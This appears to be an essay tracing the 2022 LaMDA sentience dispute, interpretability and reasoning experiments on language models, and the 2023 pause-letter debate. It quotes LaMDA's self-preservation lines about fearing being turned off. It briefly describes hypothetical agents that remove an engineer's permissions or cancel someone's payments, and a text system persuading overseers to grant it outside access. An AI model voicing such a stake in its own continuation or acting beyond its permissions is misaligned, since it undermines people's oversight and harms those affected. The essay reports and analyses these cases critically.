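
Weidinger and colleagues warned in December 2021 that people might credit a human-sounding chatbot with empathy. Six months later, Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, was sentient. Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation and had begun checking in autumn 2021 whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe it was sentient after noticing, during conversations about religion, that LaMDA's replies included references to its rights and personhood. Tiku (2022) broke the story in the Washington Post on 11 June, in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*.

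Lemoine had worked at Google for seven years and had helped develop an algorithm for removing bias from machine learning systems. He was also an ordained priest. He told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. In April he shared a document with senior executives titled *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, which said that nobody could yet answer the question definitively but that Google should take it seriously.

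Two executives, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, looked into Lemoine's claims and rejected them. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and complained to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical conduct. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Just before he lost access to his account, he emailed 200 colleagues under the subject line "LaMDA is sentient", and nobody replied.

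Google fired the engineer in July 2022 (Reuters, *Google fires engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient*). It said that he had violated company policies and that his claims were "wholly unfounded". It also told Engadget that LaMDA had been through 11 separate reviews (*Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*).

### The interview

The main evidence for Lemoine's claim is the interview he published under the same title as his document (Lemoine, 2022). He and a collaborator joined several chat sessions into one text and edited some of their own questions but none of LaMDA's answers. Early on, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA answered that it was "in fact, a person". Later he told it that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers of this.

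In the most quoted passage, LaMDA was asked what it was afraid of and produced a sentence about "a very deep fear of being turned off", followed by the claim that this "would be exactly like death for me". It also produced the line "I don't want to be an expendable tool".

Some of LaMDA's other answers can't be true. Its replies mention spending time with family, meditating every day, and feeling lonely after days without conversation. But a model of this kind computes only when it has text to respond to, so between messages nothing is running that could wait or feel lonely. If those statements are invented, the statement about death needs support beyond the fact that LaMDA produced it.

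*Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine who claimed AI chatbot has become sentient* (Cabral, 2022) quotes Lemoine's argument that LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent in its communications about what it wants". Tiku's session is evidence against this. When she asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine explained that LaMDA had told her what she wanted to hear because she had never treated it like a person. That may well be right, but it would explain LaMDA's answers to him equally well.

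### How Google trained LaMDA

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had described the system in January. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, and Google pretrained it to predict the next token in 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and other web text. Crowdworkers then rated replies for whether they were safe, sensible, specific to the conversation, and interesting, which could mean "likely to 'catch someone's attention'" or unexpected or witty. Google fine-tuned the model to predict these ratings for its own draft replies. The system discards drafts that seem unsafe and sends the one that scores highest on

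3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability of a favourable rating.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it is afraid of, and it drafts two answers. LaMDA's formula scores each answer for sensibleness, specificity and interestingness, then adds the scores, counting sensibleness three times. With invented scores, "Nothing, really" might get 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10, for a total of 3.10. An answer about being afraid of being switched off might get 0.85, 0.90 and 0.70, for a total of 4.15. The system would send the second answer, because the formula favours a vivid answer over a dull one.

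Google also trained LaMDA to support factual claims with sources, but exempted claims the model made on behalf of an "improvised persona", such as having baked three cakes last week. A claim to meditate daily would probably also be exempt. The training therefore encouraged colourful answers and did little to check what the model said about itself.

For the training on sources, Thoppilan and colleagues gave LaMDA access to a calculator, a translator and a search system, and crowdworkers corrected its statements to show it how to look things up. The model drafts a reply, then writes either a query, which the software sends to the tools, or a message to the user. The software adds the results to the text, and the process repeats until the model addresses the user or reaches a limit, which was four queries in one example.

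In that example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the model's draft reply said that she had inspired Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The model searched twice, found no support for this, and replaced the claim with a remark that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement. When the largest model used these tools, known sources could support 73.2% of its replies that contained claims about the world.

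This is already the loop that turns a language model into an agent, though a very limited version. The model chose its own queries and how many to make, but it could only get back text and could not change a file or message anyone but the user. In the terms Chan and colleagues use for degrees of agency, its actions had almost no direct impact.

### The parrot as a reply

In *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient' is ridiculous*, Kahn (2022) reported that well-known AI researchers were nearly unanimous that Lemoine was wrong. Many gave reasons similar to those in the parrot paper. Bender told Tiku that we have machines that generate words mindlessly but "haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind behind them". She also said terms such as "learning" and "neural nets" suggest a false likeness to the human brain.

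Gebru and Mitchell (2022) made the connection explicit in *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, published in the Washington Post six days after Tiku's article. They recalled that they had called such systems stochastic parrots and had described the risk that people "impute communicative intent to things that seem humanlike". Lemoine was a striking example because he worked on these systems for a living.

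Their summary of the phrase differs slightly from the 2021 definition. They wrote that language models "parrot back language based on what they've seen before", which is closer to saying that models repeat their training text. Readers who met the phrase in a newspaper therefore got a cruder claim than the original, which was that models combine linguistic forms by probability.

They also objected that calling a product sentient shifts blame away from the company that made it, much as Weidinger and colleagues had warned. This is a reasonable worry about chatbots in general, but it fits the LaMDA case badly because Google itself insisted that LaMDA was only software. Its spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, told Tiku that such systems "imitate the types of exchanges found in millions of sentences". Google's answer to Lemoine was much the same as the account given by Gebru and Mitchell, whom it had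 fired.

Gary Marcus made the case most bluntly in *Nonsense on Stilts*, where he called LaMDA "a spreadsheet for words" and compared it to foreign Scrabble players who use English words to score points without knowing what they mean. Unlike a car's navigation system, he wrote, LaMDA "doesn't even try to connect to the world at large". This is a fair description of a model that only predicts text, but it leaves out LaMDA's search tool. Marcus also noted that Google had not given him access to LaMDA, so he was judging it from the outside, as nearly everyone was.

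The parrot argument shows why a sentence such as "I am afraid" is poor evidence of fear when it comes from a system that would produce it whether or not it felt fear. Lemoine had hardly any other evidence, so that was enough to reject his claim. But whether a system understands words has little to do with whether it feels anything, since a dog can be in pain without understanding a sentence, so the argument doesn't prove that no machine of this kind could ever feel.

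### Agüera y Arcas on understanding

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research and one of the two executives who rejected Lemoine's claim, also rejected the parrot view. He had argued in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022) that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He thought that if nobody can specify a test that separates real understanding from fake, we should drop the idea of fake understanding.

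He supported this with conversations of his own. In one, he told LaMDA that Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer, and that Bob then hides them under a cushion without her knowledge. Asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA answered that she would look in the drawer, which requires keeping track of her false belief. In another, he wrote that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and "it broke", and LaMDA replied as though the bottle had broken. When he wrote that he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball instead, LaMDA replied as though the violin had broken.

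He used Helen Keller to answer the objection that a system with only text can't know what such words mean. Keller was blind and deaf but wrote about colours through associations that came to her partly from language. An obvious weakness of the comparison, which he partly grants, is that Keller could touch and smell. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek, which she had presumably felt. The conversations are also weaker evidence than they look, because he picked them himself and admits that other replies were off-target or nonsensical. Puzzles about hidden objects and false beliefs are common in child psychology, so LaMDA's training data may have included many like his.

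He was much more cautious about attributing feelings to LaMDA. He wrote that it was "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking with indifference to the truth, because its training had rewarded sensible and specific answers whatever their content. LaMDA had no preferences of the kind people have, and it had made up the favourite island it named. But he also thought that the question of when an "it" becomes a "who" had no objective answer, and that many people would soon see neural networks as a "who".

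Two days before Tiku's article, The Economist published *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness* (2022), an essay in which the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote that he had "felt the ground shift under my feet". He suggested that consciousness may be what it is like to model oneself and others, and that predicting dialogue forces LaMDA to model people. Gebru and Mitchell criticized the essay as the kind of hype that encouraged people like Lemoine. Their complaint has some force, since someone who read that headline and then heard the same executive call a colleague's claim baseless could understandably be confused.

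His account of agency doesn't help with agentic risk. He thinks we attribute free will or agency to something when our mental picture of it can't predict what its mechanism does, and he gives the weather in a mountain pass as another example. That explains why LaMDA surprises people. But a system that steers towards an outcome can be entirely predictable, as a thermostat is.

### Feeling, understanding and pursuing goals

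The word "sentient" made it easy to confuse three separate questions: whether LaMDA felt anything, whether it understood what it said, and whether it could pursue goals. Kahn defined the word as being able to feel, and Marcus as being aware of oneself in the world. Last Week in AI's *LaMDA's Sentience is Nonsense* took Lemoine to mean something like human consciousness that might merit legal personhood. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the case showed "how prone some folks are to conflate" creativity, intelligence and consciousness, but he didn't mention goals.

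The transcript contains plenty of talk about goals. Bengio and colleagues expect capable agents to preserve themselves, but their argument is about plans, and the hospital agent needed no fear to resist maintenance. LaMDA's stated fear of being turned off sounds similar, but it came in reply to a question about fears, and there is no sign that LaMDA did anything to stay switched on. Agüera y Arcas reports a small test of the gap between its words and its behaviour. During an uncomfortable conversation about neutering pets, LaMDA replied that it had to go now. He notes that it can't go anywhere and that it keeps replying to whatever the user types next.

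LaMDA's reported request for a lawyer is the closest it came to pursuing an aim. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), Lemoine said that LaMDA had asked him to find an attorney and that he had only made the introduction. Kenton and colleagues had imagined a text system persuading its overseer to give it access to the outside world. Lemoine broke his employer's rules on LaMDA's behalf, though there was no good evidence that it had goals. A chatbot without goals can therefore still cause the kind of harm the stochastic parrots paper described, through the people who act on what it says.

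Some of the coverage tied sentience to danger. John Johnson (2022), in *Google Engineer Makes Alarming Claim About Chatbot*, opened by asking "Have our computer overlords arrived?" and wrote that if Lemoine was right, it "might be step one of a sci-fi nightmare". He also reported that Google and most experts thought Lemoine was wrong. Johnson didn't conclude that a chatbot without feelings poses no such danger, though a reader might easily do so. The newsletter Techno Sapiens described "panic about the end of humanity" on Twitter and treated it as a joke.

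Google's spokesperson said some researchers were considering "the long-term possibility of sentient or general AI", which seemed to treat the two as the same prospect. He added that it made no sense to consider that possibility by treating present chatbots as human. Vice reported that the debate led several prominent researchers to dismiss talk of "superintelligent AI" as hand-waving, so an argument about a chatbot's feelings did lead to a judgment about much more capable systems. But neither the spokesperson nor these researchers, as Vice reported them, claimed that a system without feelings can't pursue harmful goals.

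Marcus, the fiercest of the critics, treated sentience and safety as separate subjects. He told readers not to fret about sentience for another minute, but he included how to make AI safe among the serious questions. The linguist Sean Trott also separated the two in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, where he asked whether people might be exploiting the models and, as a separate question, "Could they exploit us?"

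A more common complaint was that the debate took attention away from present harms. Kenan Malik's Observer column, *Fantasy Fears and Real Issues* (2022), ran under the headline "Forget sentience… the worry is that AI copies human bias". The Next Web quoted a researcher as saying the argument over LaMDA moved the conversation "towards debating nonsense" and away from racism, sexism and the cost of computing. Lemoine seems to have had some sympathy with this view. After his dismissal he told Fortune (Prater, 2022) that he wasn't concerned with convincing the public about sentience and wanted to talk about the chatbot's bias.

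Gebru and Mitchell took the complaint furthest. They called artificial general intelligence "an imagined system" that nobody had shown to be feasible, and said that companies had a profit motive for talking about it. They were dismissing worries about advanced AI as well as hopes for it. But their argument rests on feasibility and money, so it does not depend on LaMDA's statements about its feelings.

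## Experiments on whether language models only recombine surface patterns

Lemoine and his critics argued over transcripts, which are poor evidence of how a system produces its words. In October 2022, four months after the LaMDA story broke, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, reported an experiment on the internal workings of a much smaller model. They wanted to know whether a text predictor only memorises "surface statistics", meaning a long list of correlations, or builds a model of whatever produces the text.

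Researchers have since used two kinds of experiment to test the claim that language models only recombine surface patterns. Some experiments examine and alter a model's internal activity, and their results mostly count against the claim. Others make small changes to familiar problems and check whether the model can still solve them, and some of these have produced the best evidence for the claim.

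### A board that nobody showed the model

Li and colleagues used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of squares in the order they were played, without the rules or any description of the board. A disc can change colour several times, so anyone who has only the list must work out the position to know which moves are legal.

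"Emergent World Representations" describes a GPT model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that the model hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another version on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

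The researchers then used probes to look for information about the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so most of the information came from training.

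A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's internal representation of the board changed its predictions. For example, they adjusted the model's internal activity until the probe's output for one square changed from a white disc to a black one, then let the model continue. If the model uses this representation, it should now predict moves that are legal in the altered position. In 1,000 such cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had no effect. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach.

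Later work strengthened the result. Li and colleagues had used a fairly complex probe because simple ones got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simple probe works if it is trained to label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves in turn. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and finding that the models had learned similar features of it.

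These experiments weaken the premise the octopus argument depends on, that text holds too little signal for a learner to recover anything outside it. But Othello is an easy case because the moves fully determine the position, whereas ordinary writing is an incomplete and often false record of the world. The model's internal representation of the board also has no link to any physical board, so Bender and Koller could still deny that the model knows what a disc is.

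Good predictions don't guarantee a good inner model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The models nearly always gave valid directions, but the map the researchers reconstructed from them included streets that don't exist, and performance fell sharply when a few closed streets forced detours. It is safer to conclude that next-token prediction sometimes generates world models than to say, as Lakel (2025) does in *From LLM to LDM*, that the Othello work proved it does.

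### A rhyme chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, did not write rhyming couplets the way researchers at the company had expected. They thought it would improvise most of the second line and then look for a last word that rhymed and made sense, as a model that produces one token at a time could do.

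Researchers gave a language model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". To see how it produced the rhyme, they built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", components that each respond to something a person can recognise, such as a word or topic. They traced how these features influenced one another. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

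They tested this by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but did not rhyme. The earlier words in the line changed along with the last one, so the planned ending helped determine them.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their copy of the model leaves some of the original's computation unexplained. Anthropic was also studying its own product. The finding concerns the order in which the model works and does not establish that the result is original, since "grab it" and "rabbit" may well have rhymed somewhere in the training text.

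### Sums about kiwis and towers of discs

Researchers at Apple produced the best-known evidence on the other side in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates, then swapped names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. The models' scores varied between versions, usually fell when the numbers changed, and fell further as the questions grew longer.

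One test added an irrelevant detail to arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Such details cut accuracy by up to 65% across the models tested. Mirzadeh and colleagues found no evidence of formal reasoning and concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data.

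Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, replied that chance could explain much of the variation. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3 points, so it could score 86 on one set and 94 on another with no change in ability. They also noted that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder.

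The kiwi result is harder to explain away. A child might also subtract the small kiwis, assuming a teacher wouldn't mention them for no reason, but a careful adult would not. But the failure was shrinking as models improved. Accuracy fell by only 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

In June 2025 another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

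The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on easy puzzles, and sometimes did worse. They did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles became harder, the reasoning models wrote more at first and then less, although they had room to continue. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason.

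Part of this result was a mistake. In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, so the models scored zero on problems that cannot be solved. Alex Lawsen pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude Opus as its first author. He also argued that writing out every move for a large Tower of Hanoi tests how much text a model can output, and reported that several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle. Lawsen later said that he had begun the reply as a joke and that it contained errors. The program is also weaker evidence than it seems, because programming textbooks often include this exercise and a model that only recombined its training text could probably reproduce it.

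Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable versions of the river puzzle, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. But models still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, and the limit on output length didn't fully explain this. The original paper was therefore wrong about the river puzzle but at least partly right about the Tower of Hanoi.

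Later results depended a great deal on the software around the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system asked a language model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The result shows that a model's failure in a single long answer is a poor guide to what a system built on that model can do. It doesn't show that the model could have devised the procedure, which people had supplied.

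### Translating between invented languages

Apple's researchers looked for failures on slightly altered problems. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) instead looks for successes on problems so odd that familiar patterns should mislead a model. It targets the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", the claim that surface statistics explain everything a model does.

The researchers described rules for invented languages in plain English and gave no examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3 with its step-by-step "thinking" on and off, OLMo 2, and a base version of Llama 3, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model answered each task 50 times.

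The simplest experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might produce such pairs just because it has seen them in the prompt, so the researchers compared three conditions. In the first, they asked for an ordinary English story. In the second, they listed the rare pairs but still asked for an English story. In the third, they described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the output.

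| Model | English story | English story, pairs listed | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Llama 3, base | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Seeing the pairs had a small effect on most of the models, and the instruction to use them had a huge effect. The exception was Llama, whose stories in the "new language" did not differ reliably from those it wrote after only seeing the list.

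In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". In English, neighbouring verbs tend to be related in meaning, so a model that followed familiar patterns would add a similar verb. When the researchers specified that the extra verb should be unrelated, the paired verbs became less similar in meaning, but the models marked fewer verbs correctly.

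The hardest tasks asked for translation from one invented language into another. In one pair, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, while "-jx" changes from present to past and "-kz" from future to present. A model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. A harder version has about 17 such rules and uses mostly numbers and punctuation, so that the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. On this version, Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, and was sometimes exactly right. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

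The researchers searched eight large bodies of training text for 19 distinctive strings from the tasks and found only one of them, in unrelated passages. They can't rule out that a commercial model was trained on something similar, but it seems unlikely that the answers were memorised.

An exact answer on the harder translation task is strong evidence against the hypothesis, because it is hard to see how surface statistics could produce one. The researchers' claim to have refuted it for base models too is less convincing. Llama, the model closest to pure text prediction, failed the hardest task, and its results barely changed in the story task. It beat random strings on the easier translation task, but some copying might have helped, because the correct answer uses letters that also appear in the prompt. The results therefore support a claim about models with further training more than one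 about models trained only to predict the next token.

The study has other limitations. It is a preprint and covers only part of a larger project. Because of a copying error, two of the three wordings in the condition that only listed the rare pairs were identical. The researchers judged outputs without examining the models' internal activity, and they say they have not demonstrated reasoning or human-like understanding. GPT-4o and Llama 3 both date from 2024, so Bowman's earlier complaint about tests of outdated models could also apply to the failures.

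OLMo's results are a reason to be cautious about standard tests. It scored 87.6% on GSM8K and 85.6% on a test of following instructions, but its median score on the harder translation was zero.

### Can an experiment refute a metaphor?

Bender wouldn't accept even a flawless experiment of this kind as a refutation, since in *Stochastic Parrots* she calls the phrase a description and not a hypothesis. A metaphor such as "time is money" points out a resemblance, which people judge as apt or misleading but can't test in a laboratory. If "parrot" means that developers trained the system on linguistic form alone and that no speaker meant anything by its output, then a system that plans a rhyme still fits the description.

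This defends the phrase, but not everything in the passage that introduced it. Bender and colleagues also wrote there that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and Othello-GPT is a counterexample. It is a language model by their definition, because it was trained only to predict strings, and it uses an internal representation of the board to choose its output.

The claim that language models have no model of the world was doubtful even for the large models of 2021. A defender could argue that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" meant those models, not a small one built for a board game. But Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that BERT's internal activity for colours matched the geometry of a standard colour space. This is a limited model of a small part of the world, but the claim rules out any model at all.

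The passage's term "haphazardly" doesn't fit a line that a model composes to reach an ending it has already chosen, unless the word means only that the model has no regard for meaning. The passage also denies that models have communicative intent, which none of these experiments tests.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* accepts that "stochastic parrot" suited models trained only to predict text, but argues that people should drop the metaphor for reasoning models. Developers train these models partly by rewarding answers that a program can check, and the models use their own written steps to test ideas and correct mistakes, whereas a parrot learns nothing from what it has just said. Bender may disagree, but any argument about whether the metaphor still fits has to consider what the systems now do.

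### Inner models, plans and lasting aims

A model of the world helps a system predict what will happen, but doesn't give it a preference about what should happen. Othello-GPT keeps track of the board but doesn't choose moves in order to win. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* contrasts it with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program trained to choose moves that win games.

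The contrast is less sharp for another version of Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on about 110,000 championship games. They found that the predictions of the version trained on random games depended almost entirely on the squares that make a move legal, while those of the championship version also depended on many others, as expert players' choices do. By imitating people who were trying to win, the championship version had learned some of what matters for winning. It was still predicting expert moves, though, and would have learned what matters for losing if the experts had all been trying to lose.

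Claude's choice of "rabbit" is closer to a goal, because it steers several words towards an ending. But the plan ends with the line, and when the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "green", the model did nothing to restore it. None of these experiments tested for a lasting aim, which would have to persist over many steps, influence choices in different situations, and survive obstacles.

Software can make a short plan last longer by keeping an agent's earlier output in its text, so that a plan written at one step is still there at the next. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* suggests that training models on long chains of reasoning may teach them what producing a piece of text does, as well as what it means. The researchers see this as a route to agent-like behaviour that does not require intention. In their hypothetical example, an agent cancels a person's recent payments, including the rent,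 and the person may be evicted as a result of what the model processes as a series of operations on symbols.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call a system an "agentic tool" if it can pursue specified goals with some independence while people still set its objectives and limits. The term avoids suggesting that the software has human-like intentions. It fits the hospital agent as long as the agent only keeps the appointment system running, but it fits less well once the agent removes an engineer's permissions, because nobody at the hospital specified that.

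Language models' failure on long puzzles isn't much reassurance about agentic risk, because a harmful action such as removing someone's permissions may take a single command, far fewer steps than the 1,023 correct moves needed to solve a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi.

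## The 2023 letter calling for a pause and the parrot authors' answer

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the dispute over language models shifted from what they are to whether to keep building bigger ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause and cited the parrot paper in its first footnote. Three days later the paper's four listed authors replied that the "powerful digital minds" the institute worried about were imaginary.

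### The request and the footnote

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens by claiming that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. The institute described laboratories racing to build digital minds that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood their information channels with propaganda.

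The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks on machine-made media, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. Roughly 2,000 people signed within days, and the total eventually reached 31,810.

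The footnote to the opening claim cites 12 works as evidence, including the 2021 parrot paper. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the citations in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". By that standard, citing the parrot paper was a mistake. It supports the part of the sentence about risk but not the description of the systems as having human-competitive intelligence, because Bender and colleagues had argued that language models do damage without understanding anything.

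Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, had a similar complaint. She had argued that present-day AI could worsen climate change and the risk of nuclear war, and she told Reuters that it didn't need human-level intelligence to do so. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and another cited researcher, stood by the letter. He thought it sensible to consider unlikely events that would be devastating.

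### The reply from the paper's authors

Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell published their reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with the letter's proposal for watermarks, which they had made themselves in 2021, and that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions alone. They rejected most of the letter's other points, though some of their arguments were stronger than others.

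The four authors wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" of AI, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They were right that the institute had not mentioned workers or data, but wrong about synthetic media, since it had asked about propaganda and wanted watermarks. On power, the institute had objected to executives making the decisions but had not mentioned the inequality that worried the four authors.

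The parrot authors also argued that talk of "digital minds" persuades people that there is a being behind the text, so people trust the output too much and credit the software with agency that belongs to the companies. They wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." The institute had asked the builders to pause and had called for liability, so the two sides disagreed less about law than about language. Still, a reader of the letter could easily focus on minds that might outsmart us and forget the firms that decide to train them.

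The four authors also objected to the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever the laboratories produce. They saw the race to build larger models as a series of choices companies make for profit, and wanted regulation to shape those choices. This seems to me their best point against the letter, because a six-month pause implies that the larger models will come afterwards. They added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make the decisions either, and that migrants under automated border surveillance, gig workers, artists and the people who filter toxic output should have a say.

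They attributed the institute's priorities to longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the very long-term future, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. They also noted that the institute had listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, although its harms are real and continue today. These criticisms apply more to the institute than to the signatories, many of whom had no connection with it.

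The parrot authors instead wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, clear labels on synthetic media, and laws that hold companies to account for their products' output. They did not say whether laboratories should pause. They called the prospect of an AI system escaping human control imaginary, without arguing that it could not happen, and turned to the harms they could document. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

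### Sceptics who signed

Gary Marcus, who had called LaMDA a spreadsheet for words nine months earlier, signed the letter. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a post written the same week, he said that his opinion of language models had not changed and that he still thought they had little to do with superintelligence. He was worried about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable software that is widely used and has access to the world. His example was Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate other software. He argued that intelligence matters less than access, since "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world".

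Other signatories also did not fit the usual division. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists Ernest Davis, who had attacked foundation models with Marcus in 2021, and Stuart Russell, whose phrase "randomized parrots" had helped inspire Bender's. Yoshua Bengio signed too, although he and Marcus had quarrelled publicly about AI in 2019. Yudkowsky thought the letter did not go nearly far enough and called for a complete halt to building larger systems.

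Marcus signed the letter with reservations, one of which Mitchell shared. When he announced his signature, he asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean when OpenAI had published no details of the model's design or training data. In June he said in an interview carried by the Taipei Times (2023) that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", but that people were building systems they could not control well.

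Marcus has also said that his fears depend little on whether neural networks understand the world. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks they do, and Marcus thinks they don't. Yet Marcus writes in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that both are deeply worried and have been converging on what to do about it. Their shared worry doesn't prove that the danger is real, but Marcus's example shows that scepticism about language models need not lead to scepticism about risk.

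### From no understanding to no danger

The argument missing from the reply appears, at least in outline, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an opinion article by Alex Hanna and Bender. They compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers any question with a stock phrase. They deny that the models understand or reason, and they describe machines "going rogue" as a fantasy that distracts regulators. Bender supplied the sales motive in her 2026 interview with El Español. Laid out in full, the argument would run roughly like this:

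1. Language models do not understand the text they produce and cannot reason.
2. A system that neither understands nor reasons has no goals.
3. A system without goals cannot escape human control in pursuit of them.
4. So the fear of losing control of systems built on language models is a fear of something fictional.
5. The fiction helps AI companies to sell, because it makes their products look powerful.
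6. So regulators should set the fear aside and deal with harms that are happening now.

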